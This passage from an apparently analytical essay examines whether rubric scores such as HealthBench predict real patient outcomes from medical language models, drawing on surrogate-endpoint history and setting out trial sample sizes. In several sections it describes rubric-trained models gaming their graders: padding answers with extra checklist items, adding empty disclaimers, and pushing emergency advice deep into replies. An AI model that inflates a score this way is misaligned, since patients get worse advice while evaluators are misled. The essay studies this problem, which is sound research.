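| Asking for missing information | The advice fits the actual case | An extra exchange before the advice | Supported |
| Including the critical advice | The patient doesn't miss a vital step | Very little | Plausible |
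| Covering many further points | One of them may matter to a few readers | Long answers with more false statements | No visible benefit |
| Adding caveats specific to the case | The reader knows when to change course | A sentence or two | Plausible |
| Adding general disclaimers | The reader may trust the model less | Clutter | No visible benefit |
| Recommending a necessary test or referral | An earlier diagnosis | Money and time | Plausible |
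| Recommending routine extra tests | An occasional unexpected finding | Money and false alarms | No visible benefit |
| Writing complete notes | The next clinician knows what happened | Reading time, copied errors | Plausible |

### Stating an emergency referral clearly

Rubrics often give many points for telling someone to seek emergency care, as in the hemophilia example. To benefit, the reader only has to notice and follow one instruction.

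Including correct advice somewhere in a reply may not be enough to help the patient. In the British study, GPT-4o chose the right level of care much more often than Llama 3 when the models were tested without users, but people using the two models did about equally well. Training can also make urgent instructions appear later in a reply. In an example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a rubric-trained model first mentions calling 911 after 2,165 characters, or about a minute and a half of reading. A rubric can penalize this directly. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, gives its lowest mark for conversation quality to replies so wordy that they obscure key information.

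No trial seems to have tested whether putting the referral at the top of an answer leads more people to go to the hospital. Written cases like the British ones would be a cheap way to start testing this.

The drawback of referring people to emergency care is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people consult a model and 10 of them have an emergency. A model that refers all 10, and wrongly refers 5 percent of the others, sends about 50 people to the emergency department unnecessarily. Many physicians would accept five needless visits for each necessary one, but a crowded hospital might not.

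### Asking for missing information

A model can't consider a symptom that nobody mentions. Ranji says in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that LLMs diagnose accurately in simulated studies when given a structured, curated summary of the case. Clinicians learn to write such summaries, but patients don't, and in the British study many of them left out something important.

Asking about a user's circumstances before answering has the best support of the nine behaviors in the table. Users in Google's blinded study preferred a model that did this, and in the Chinese hospital trial, an interview by the PreA chatbot shortened consultations by 28.7 percent. But neither study showed that patients made better decisions or recovered sooner.

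Developers can teach a model to ask users for missing details. Heo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, trained a medical model partly on conversations that initially withheld some of the user's details. Its score on the HealthBench Hard conversations that test this skill rose from 22.9 to 47.3. They also prompted four models to ask focused questions, state their assumptions and check the premises of a request. All four scored higher on HealthBench Professional with the prompt, even after scores were adjusted for length.

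However, HealthBench grades only one reply, so it rewards a model for asking a question but can't check whether the model uses the answer well. In the British study, further details from a participant sometimes led a model to add wrong answers to a correct one. Questions also take time, so a model should tell the parent of the drowsy, feverish child that the child must be seen today before asking about weight and other medicines.

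### Covering more points

HealthBench's criteria most often assess completeness. Whether complete answers protect patients depends on how much harm comes from missing advice and how much from wrong advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) counted these two kinds of harm separately.

One study took 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and listed about 42 possible actions for each, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated how much harm could result from taking each action inappropriately or from omitting it. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

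The 31 models made at least one severe error in 9 to 22 percent of cases. Omissions accounted for 50.2 percent of all harmful errors and 76.6 percent of the severe ones, so saying little is not a safe strategy. A hypothetical adviser that only offered reassurance would have made a severe error in 29 percent of cases, more than any of the models.

The 76.6 percent figure partly reflects the makeup of the lists. Even a program that picked actions at random made mostly omissions (63.9 percent of its severe errors), presumably because the lists contain more vital actions than dangerous ones. The harm is also hypothetical, since no patient received the models' advice. A primary care doctor might take an obvious step that the model left out, but a patient using the model alone often wouldn't.

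The study also gives little support to completeness as a general goal. Wu and colleagues defined completeness as the share of cases in which a model recommended every action whose omission could cause at least moderate harm. Across 176 models and combinations of models, the correlation between completeness and overall safety score was only 0.16. Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint, the tendency to avoid recommendations of doubtful value. GPT-5 was a restrained model, and a prompt that made it less restrained improved its safety. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended a lot of care of doubtful value.

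Including the few vital steps in an answer seems to matter much more than covering many items, but rubrics that add up points reward both. In one training experiment, naming another checklist item raised the reward far more than deleting the key recommendation lowered it.

Extra points also burden the reader. British participants chose among the models' suggested conditions barely better than chance, so a longer list would probably not have helped them. Clinicians can lose time too. A researcher interviewed by Medical Economics asks whether a model could delay a stroke patient's care by an hour by working through possibilities that should never have been on its list.

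### What the length adjustment corrects

OpenAI tries to limit padding by adjusting HealthBench scores for length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, measured how scores changed with length and turned the result into a linear penalty:

adjusted score = score − penalty × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is measured in characters, and scores run from 0 to 100. The penalty is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, 2.99 for HealthBench and 3.92 for HealthBench Hard.

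The penalty is only 0.20 for the consensus criteria alone, so longer answers seem to raise scores mainly on the criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. The penalty may also be small because models already score about 95 on the consensus criteria, which leaves little room for longer answers to improve the score.

Heo and colleagues show how much the adjustment can change scores on HealthBench Hard. The average lengths below are calculated from the difference between the two scores. The last two rows show a different version of the model, trained with two kinds of rubric reward.

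| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted | Average length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 | 4,100 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.6 | 41.2 | 1,700 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 38.3 | 32.0 | 2,800 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT (KMed's starting point) | 23.0 | 18.5 | 2,600 |
| Trained with points added up | 56.2 | 3.8 | 8,700 |
| Trained with one overall score | 50.5 | 31.9 | 4,400 |

After adjustment, KMed-31B drops from first to third among the top three models, and its gain over its starting point shrinks from 18.9 points to 6.8. The model trained with points added up had the highest unadjusted score but the lowest adjusted one, so a developer who looked only at the unadjusted score would have chosen it.

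The length adjustment does less to discourage short additions. Suppose a HealthBench rubric has 50 positive points, and a 100-character sentence might meet a criterion worth 5 of them. Meeting it would raise the score by 10 percentage points, while the length adjustment would subtract 0.6. Adding the sentence raises the expected score if it has more than a 6 percent chance of meeting the criterion, so a model can still gain by mentioning items in case the rubric rewards them.

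The length penalty also depends only on the number of characters, so it deducts as much for 500 characters of vital warning as for 500 characters of filler. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared answers from writers with different styles. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, but writers who used more than twice as many characters overall scored no better than concise ones. The graders seem to have rewarded coverage rather than length itself.

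An answer can even gain points by leaving out a vital warning if the rubric doesn't include it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* also adjusts for length, but it handles a related danger better by giving zero to any answer with a safety-critical error, however short the answer is.

Developers can also adjust answer length to suit the scoring formula. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models that was told to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters on HealthBench Professional. Its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which adds 4.7 points from the smaller length penalty alone. This may well have helped readers, because the instructions were to cut filler but never doses, time limits or warning signs. But cutting the same amount less carefully would have earned the same 4.7 points.

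Scores can also rise without longer answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 on HealthBench before adjustment for length, compared with 50.9 for GPT-5.5 Instant, with answers that were 21 percent shorter. After adjustment, the gain was 3.6 points, about two-thirds of which came from the shorter answers.

### Adding caveats

Rubrics can reward a model both for admitting uncertainty and for warning the reader. A warning such as "Go to the hospital if she becomes hard to wake" could help because it gives a parent a sign to watch for and an action to take if it appears, which a disclaimer like "This is not medical advice" does not.

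Training experiments suggest that models easily learn the second kind. In one, the model learned to add many more disclaimers, but LLM judges working without a rubric rated its answers slightly less safe than before. LLM judges are unreliable on safety, so this is only modest evidence that disclaimers are useless. It does show that a model can earn points for disclaimers without becoming noticeably safer.

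KMed-31B made its largest gain, from 25.1 to 50.1, on the HealthBench Hard conversations that test how a model handles uncertainty. Its score on accuracy criteria rose much less, from 34.9 to 44.0. The model may have become better at recognizing what it doesn't know, or it may just hedge more often. One way to find out would be to check whether its answers are wrong more often when it hedges, because otherwise the hedging doesn't help readers judge which answers to doubt.

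Stating uncertainty could help patients because people follow confident advice even when it's wrong, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did. But readers may learn to skip a warning that appears in every answer. No study described so far has measured whether specific caveats make patients return sooner when they get worse.

### Recommending tests and referrals

A necessary test can lead to an earlier diagnosis, and Wu and colleagues found that failing to recommend important tests was a major source of potential harm. But models also recommend many tests that physicians don't.

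Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues published the most direct measurement in NEJM AI in 2026. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), they gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 outpatient and emergency visits and had each write a care plan. They then priced the tests and referrals in these plans and in the treating physicians' plans at 2026 Medicare rates.

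TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports that plans by 20 general-purpose models cost $314 per visit on average, 3.2 times the physicians' $97. The models' individual averages ranged from $209 to $599. Tests cost $176 in the models' plans and $71 in the physicians', which explains about half of the difference, and extra referrals explain most of the rest. Plans by systems built for medicine were no less expensive. Telling the models to be cost-conscious only narrowed the gap.

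Physicians ordered no tests in 66.5 percent of visits, and most of the extra testing came in these visits. Depending on the model, the plans added tests in 45 to 79 percent of those visits, often a standard set that included a blood count, a metabolic panel, and thyroid and cholesterol tests.

Such tests can harm patients as well as cost money. A laboratory's normal range usually covers 95 percent of healthy people, so a healthy person with 20 independent results has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one abnormal value. Results from the same blood sample are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but many healthy people would still face repeat tests and worry.

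The extra care may still have been useful, since the study followed no patients. The notes may also leave out tests that the physician had already done. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the models' plans included guideline-recommended care that the physician had omitted. Those additions could benefit patients, but most plans had none.

The full $217 difference would arise only if clinicians followed every recommendation. Health workers in the Nigerian study followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations. If physicians followed a third of the extra recommendations, and those cost about as much as the ones they didn't follow, the cost would rise by roughly $72 per visit, from $97 to $169. In Nigeria, the LLM's feedback led to somewhat more tests of little clinical use. But advice from a model doesn't always raise costs, since patients at Penda whose clinician had AI Consult spent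 slightly less on antibiotics.

Other evidence on overtesting is mixed. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Manage an Entire Medical Decision Process?* describes another study in which a model tended to order more tests than an experienced physician. But *AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026) reports that models usually avoid low-value tests, though they occasionally order them. The format may explain part of the conflict, since a model may reject a doubtful test when a question draws attention to it but include the same test in an open-ended plan.

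Better diagnosis also doesn't always require more expensive testing. In *MedAction* (2026), a model trained to work through simulated cases step by step reached the right diagnosis in 70 percent of 100 cases and ordered tests worth $1,011 per case. OpenAI's o3-mini ordered $1,162 worth per case and was right in 62 percent. The untrained version of the model ordered only $841 worth but was right in 46 percent.

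The cost study didn't compare models before and after rubric training, so it can't show that the training causes the excess. But rubrics do little to prevent it. In one set of training rubrics, adding a needless high-risk test barely changed the reward. Even Wu and colleagues told their raters to ignore financial harm. A rubric could penalize tests that wouldn't change the treatment, but a physician would have to decide in advance which tests those are.

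### Writing complete notes

When a model drafts records, rubrics reward it for including everything that happened in the visit. KMed-31B's score on the writing tasks in HealthBench Professional rose from 20.9 to 41.7, the largest gain of any task type. A complete note could help a patient when another clinician takes over, for example by recording an allergy or a pending test result.

The Kenyan studies found longer and more comprehensive notes with AI Consult but no measurable improvement in patient outcomes. They weren't a good test of whether fuller notes help patients, because most patients had short illnesses and follow-up lasted only two weeks. Notes probably matter more after a hospital stay or in long-term illness. In the London comparison, reviewers predicted less harm from the model's discharge summaries than from the clinicians', but no patient was actually sent home with a summary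 the model wrote.

Longer notes also take longer to read, and a detail that a model invents may carry over into later records. A rubric that checks only for missing items won't catch invented details.

### What physicians may know that short studies miss

Physicians may have good reasons to reward a behavior even when studies find no benefit. A doctor who has seen a child die of meningitis after a reassuring phone call will want every answer about fever to mention the warning signs. Most readers will never need that information, so a study of a few thousand people would probably find no benefit from including it.

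If a warning cut a serious outcome from 1 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 2,000, a trial would need about 47,000 patients per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit, about ten times as many as the Kenyan trial had. Other benefits take years to appear, and some don't concern health outcomes. For example, a patient may want to know about an alternative treatment, and is entitled to, even if both treatments work equally well.

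This argument deserves weight, but people could use it to defend almost any habit. Physicians sometimes order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits rather than to help the patient, and Aran warns that AI could bring "defensive medicine at scale." The same caution may lead physicians to put disclaimers and unlikely diagnoses into a rubric. One way to tell criteria based on experience from those based on habit is to ask the physician who wrote a criterion what event it prevents and how often that event occurs.

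Suppose a warning takes 10 seconds to read and saves one life per million readers. That is about 116 days of combined reading time per life saved, which most people would consider worthwhile. But if the extra text makes 1 in 100,000 readers overlook an urgent referral, 10 readers per million would miss one, and a single death among them would cancel the benefit.

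## What outcome data would settle the question

Physicians who write rubrics guess how much each piece of advice matters to patients, and only data on patient outcomes can show how accurate those guesses are. Drug researchers have faced the same problem for decades with surrogate endpoints such as blood pressure and tumor size. By their standards, nobody has yet validated a rubric score. Validating one would require trials that compare models with different scores and track the patients' outcomes. Most such trials would have to be much larger than the Kenyan trial.

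### A surrogate that cost lives

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these beats are associated with almost four times the risk of death from cardiac complications. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the beats well, and US regulators approved them for patients with severe arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they saved lives.

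The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. Researchers first confirmed that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats, the surrogate measure, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to Journal Watch (1991). The difference is about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients on the drugs.

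According to Fleming and DeMets, the most important reason for such failures is that a treatment also affects patients in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. They cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent, and total deaths rose by 1 percent. A later trial of simvastatin, another cholesterol drug, found 30 percent fewer deaths overall. The same surrogate can therefore predict survival for one treatment but not for another.

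A model trained on rubrics could fail in a similar way if its answers met more criteria but made a referral easy to miss or led to needless tests. The comparison is limited because a clinician can reject bad advice before it affects the patient, whereas a drug acts directly on the heart. The arrhythmia trial shows that a strong correlation and a sensible mechanism aren't enough to establish that improving a proxy measure will help patients, but it doesn't show that rubrics are likely to fail as badly.

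### What a surrogate has to satisfy

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. If a measure is a valid surrogate, testing whether two treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, summarize his criteria as three conditions, which translate to rubrics as follows:

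| Condition | What it would mean for a rubric score |
| --- | --- |
| The treatment changes the surrogate | Switching to another model raises the score of the advice |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | Patients do better after visits in which the advice scored higher |
| The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect | If two models' advice scores the same, patients do equally well with either |

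Developers routinely show that a new model raises the score. Whether patients do better after higher-scoring advice is still untested. The requirement that the score capture the whole effect is the hardest to meet. In symbols, it is

P(failure | score, model) = P(failure | score)

so knowing which model gave the advice must add nothing once the score is known. There is already reason for doubt. In one training experiment, two models covered the physicians' criteria almost equally well, but an LLM judge strongly preferred one of them to the untrained model and rejected the other. If patients' results differed in the same way, the score would fail this condition.

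A surrogate can mislead even if it captures a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints* points out that under this condition, a treatment that changes the outcome must also change the surrogate, but a treatment may change the surrogate without helping anyone. Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may work as a surrogate for comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a rubric score might predict how patients fare with successive general models but not with a model trained on that rubric.

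Buyse and colleagues therefore use data from many trials to test whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. In ten trials of early colorectal cancer, with 10,255 patients, the correlation between the effects on survival without recurrence and on overall survival was 0.94. In another set of trials, patients whose tumors shrank lived longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage barely predicted its effect on survival.

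For rubrics, each "trial" would be a comparison between two models. These invented results show what passing and failing would look like:

| Gain in rubric score (points) | Fall in treatment failures, good surrogate | Fall in treatment failures, poor surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 6% | −2% |
| 20 | 11% | 1% |
| 30 | 18% | 4% |

Failures decrease on average in both columns, but in the right-hand column a clinic cannot predict its benefit from the size of the score gain.

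The same method gives a "surrogate threshold effect", the smallest gain on the surrogate that predicts any benefit. In early colorectal cancer it was a 7 percent reduction in the risk of recurrence or death. Nobody knows whether the equivalent for HealthBench is 2 points or 20. Finding out would take many comparisons, because even with ten trials the result can depend heavily on one of them. In advanced colorectal cancer, the correlation between effects fell from 0.99 to 0.74 when Buyse and colleagues left out one trial of 150 patients.

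### Why the existing trials can't answer this

The Kenyan trial provides only one comparison, between GPT-4o and no tool. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, describes validation from a single trial as a regression "based on one point". Ordinary care also has no rubric score, so we can't say how large the gain in rubric score was. Adding trials from other countries wouldn't solve the problem, because the tool, the clinics and the patients would all change along with the model.

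A proper test has to compare models with different rubric scores and keep everything else the same. No published trial in live care appears to have randomized between such models and followed the patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) lists the common trial comparisons, such as physicians with and without an LLM, but does not include one model against another.

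The closest studies go only as far as clinicians' opinions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from NYU Langone that compared three general models with the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on HealthBench and MedQA questions and on 100 real clinical queries, for which blinded physicians rated the answers. OpenEvidence disputes the study, and a later study that involved the company found the opposite. Neither study could settle which tool is better for patients, because both measured only the quality of answers.

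Benchmark developers face little pressure to collect outcome data. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, has a criterion for evidence that scores correlate with clinical performance, but preliminary evidence, such as agreement between models and experts, is enough for full marks.

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that a better benchmark could not make such trials unnecessary. In the British study, the models alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases, while people using them did so in 34 percent. Raman and colleagues divided this gap into steps. Success fell to 83 percent when patients rather than doctors wrote the questions, then to 64 percent in conversations with several turns. A benchmark could imitate both. The remaining 30 points, about half the gap,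 arose because people rather than models gave the final answer, and measuring that requires people. The split comes from one study and depends partly on the order of the steps, so the share can't be stated more precisely.

### A trial that changes only the model

AI Consult would suit such a trial because Korom and colleagues designed it so that Penda can replace the model without changing the rest of the software. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians within each clinic to one of two models, with the same prompt, screen and alert rules. Clinicians wouldn't need to know which model they had, whereas in the Kenyan trial they inevitably knew whether they had the tool. A stronger model may be slower, so the software should delay the faster model's replies to match.

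The choice of which models to compare matters most. Newer models tend to score higher than older ones on nearly every test, so a trial comparing an old model with a new one can't show whether rubric scores predict the benefit better than exam scores do. A second comparison should use the same model before and after rubric training, to test directly whether gains on rubrics help patients.

Comparing models that different measures rank differently would also be useful. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the small GPT-4.1 nano outscored GPT-4o on HealthBench at one twenty-fifth of the cost. Both models are old now, but they are a good example. If the HealthBench score is a valid surrogate for patient outcomes, Penda could have saved money and helped its patients by switching to GPT-4.1 nano. Many clinicians would doubt that. In *Benchmarking large language models and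 clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) had blinded physicians rate five models on 507 Kenyan cases. Ratings like these could reveal pairs of models that HealthBench and local physicians rank in opposite orders.

During the trial, the researchers would score a sample of the actual advice with physician-written rubrics, since a model's HealthBench score comes from chat replies rather than alerts. They would also record prescriptions, tests, errors, treatment failures, hospital admissions and deaths. If the higher-scoring model helped, these records would show at which step between the advice and the patient's outcome the benefit arose.

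### How many patients it would take

The usual formula for comparing two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, is

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 corresponds to 80 percent power and the usual 5 percent significance level. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, this gives about 10,800 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial with a design effect of 1.5, to allow for patients sharing clinicians, and a 10 percent loss to follow-up. With the same allowances, each group needs 10,800 × 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 18,000 patients, and the trial needs 36,000.

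| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.0% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.8% | 244,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.37% to 0.27% | 167,000 |

The top row shows the effect the Kenyan trial was planned to detect, though the trial's target of 9,000 patients was slightly larger than the row's. Even a fall to 1.5 percent is optimistic for a comparison of two models, because it is about as large as the trial's adjusted estimate of the effect of having the tool at all, and a better model will probably add less.

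The main bottleneck is the number of clinicians, not patients, since Penda alone has more than 1,000 visits a day. At about 90 patients each, 36,000 patients would require 400 clinicians, and Penda has just over 100. Running the trial for longer wouldn't make up for this. A design effect of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies that ρ, the share of the variation that lies between clinicians, is about 0.0056. However many patients one clinician sees, those patients provide no more information than 1 ÷ ρ, or about 180, independently randomized patients. To reach the equivalent of 10,800 independently randomized patients per group, the trial would need at least 60 clinicians in each group, and with only that many, the number of patients needed would be impossibly large. With 200 clinicians in total, it would need at least 60,000 patients.

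Researchers could make the trial smaller by enrolling only patients at higher risk, such as infants or people with several illnesses. If treatment failed in 10 percent of them, detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate would take about 6,700 patients rather than 36,000. The result might not apply to ordinary visits, but errors are most likely to harm these higher-risk patients.

The software could also choose a model at random for every visit. Each clinician would then use both models, so differences between clinicians would largely cancel out and about 24,000 patients would be enough. But clinicians learn from the tool. In the earlier Kenyan study, those who had it triggered fewer red alerts as the weeks passed. A clinician who learned something from the better model would apply that lesson to the other model's patients too, making the models look more alike.

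A trial could randomize even fewer patients by including only visits where the two models' advice differs, since a better model can help only in those. Suppose the software ran both models on every visit, and their alert colors differed in half of them. If failures were equally common in all visits, an overall fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent would mean a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 percent in the visits where the models disagreed. The trial would then need to randomize about 5,100 patients, out of 10,300 seen. This design would miss any benefit from better wording of an alert with the same color, but it seems the most practical option for a network of Penda's size.

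Phoning tens of thousands of patients and having physicians review each reported failure is expensive. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether a language model could do some of this work in a multicenter trial (*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*). A model that judges outcomes should not see the clinic notes, or it might favor patients whose clinician wrote well, as the LLM raters in the earlier Kenyan study may have done.

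### Ruling out harm

A clinic that wants a cheaper or faster model may only need proof that it isn't meaningfully worse than the current one. Before the trial, researchers set a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. The new model passes if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that margin. If both models had a true treatment failure rate of 2.0 percent, a trial with a margin of 5 extra failures per 1,000 patients would need about 41,000 patients. For deaths and hospital admissions, a trial with a margin of 1 extra event per 1,000 would need about 190,000.

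Agweyu and colleagues set no margin in advance. Their adjusted estimate allows for at most 1 extra failure per 1,000, so it would have met a margin of 5 per 1,000. The raw counts would not have met it, because their interval reaches about 7 extra failures per 1,000 even before accounting for clustering. After the first safety review, two outside academics calculated that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

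### Cheaper measures

A less expensive intermediate step is the Nigerian method, in which physicians who have examined a patient judge the care plans written before and after the LLM's feedback. With about 450 patients, Abaluck and colleagues could reliably detect a change of about 4.5 percentage points in the share of plans with an error. Researchers comparing two models, with 450 patients for each, could detect a difference of about 6 points. Because the feedback did not affect the patients' treatment, researchers could safely test weak models as well as strong ones.

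Laboratory tests add a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Of every 100 patients eligible for anemia testing, about 11 had symptoms and an abnormal result, and the health workers' first plans left out the test for 10 of those 11. A better model could improve on that considerably, and well-written notes couldn't hide a failure to improve.

The physicians also estimated how much healthy life a patient would lose by following each plan. After the feedback, the share of plans with a severe expected loss fell by about 1 percentage point from about 3 percent, although this could be due to chance. If the drop is real, most of the benefit is in a few visits with serious mistakes, and it would barely change an average score.

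All of these measures are still surrogates, though they are much closer to patient outcomes than a rubric score is. Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates for deciding which treatments deserve a large trial, but rarely as that trial's main result. It would be sensible to drop weak models by rubric score, check the rest against patient examinations and laboratory tests, and run the large trial only on the most promising pair. Recording the surrogates in that trial too would show which of them predict treatment failure, which could allow later trials to be smaller.

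### Reusing the Kenyan data

The Kenyan trial's data could give a first answer sooner. Agweyu and colleagues promise to release clinicians' de-identified notes, GPT-4o's advice and alert colors, patients' outcomes, and the experts' ratings of 2,000 cases. The release is due within 12 months of the June 2026 publication, and researchers can apply for access earlier.

Physicians who don't know how the patients fared could write a rubric for each visit and score the advice. Researchers would then test whether treatment failures were more common after low-scoring advice. Shah and colleagues report a cost of $29.50 per clinician-written rubric, so 1,000 rubrics would cost about $30,000.

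The main problem is the small number of failures. At the trial's failure rate, 2,000 cases would contain only about 40. The comparison group had the tool switched off, so probably only half of the cases include any advice to score, which leaves about 20 failures. The analysis could then reliably detect a link only if about 74 percent of the successful visits had higher-scoring advice than the average failure. If the release covers every visit with the tool, it would include 102 failures, and the analysis could detect a weaker link, where that share is 61 percent.

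A link between rubric scores and patient outcomes would also be hard to interpret. Very sick patients tend to have complicated notes, which may lead to lower-scoring advice, and their treatment fails more often regardless of the advice. Adjusting for age and diagnosis would remove only part of this bias. Because all the advice came from one model, the analysis could show only that higher-scoring advice goes with better results for individual patients, not that a higher-scoring model would improve results. Tumor shrinkage was linked to better results for individual patients but failed to predict which treatments prolonged life.

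Giving the same notes to other models would be more informative. The tool's full prompt is public, and Penda and its software supplier offer a test version of the record system for $700 plus up to $500 a month. Researchers could check whether models with higher rubric scores flag more of the mistakes that came before treatment failures, without raising more false alarms. They wouldn't learn whether clinicians would have followed the models' warnings. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) have published a replication package for the Nigerian study. If it includes the LLM's feedback, researchers could compare rubric scores with laboratory results.

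### Which results would count for and against rubrics

Researchers should write down their predictions before such a trial, because almost any result could otherwise seem to support the rubrics.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Larger score gains go with larger falls in treatment failure, including for rubric-trained models | The score is a usable surrogate for similar tools and patients |
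| Newer general models help patients, but rubric training does not | The score can help to choose between models but is a poor training target |
| Prescribing and testing improve, but a precise estimate shows no useful fall in failures | The score predicts better care, but short-term outcomes gain little from it |
| Only the notes improve | The score predicts documentation |
| Patients do worse with the higher-scoring model | Nobody should choose a model by its score alone |
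| The interval includes both a useful benefit and serious harm | The trial was too small to decide |

The evidence so far makes the second and third rows the most likely. Models trained on rubrics have often become worse in ways the rubric didn't measure, and most errors in primary care don't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. One favorable comparison wouldn't be enough to place rubrics in the top row, since something other than the score could explain it. Three or four comparisons from different clinic networks, all with the same result, would be fairly persuasive.

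Even then, the result would apply only to tools that advise clinicians. A parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish child at night has no clinician to catch a mistake, and may stop reading before the important sentence. Validating a rubric for public use would take a separate trial that randomly assigned members of the public to different models and recorded whether they sought care, how soon, and their health outcomes.
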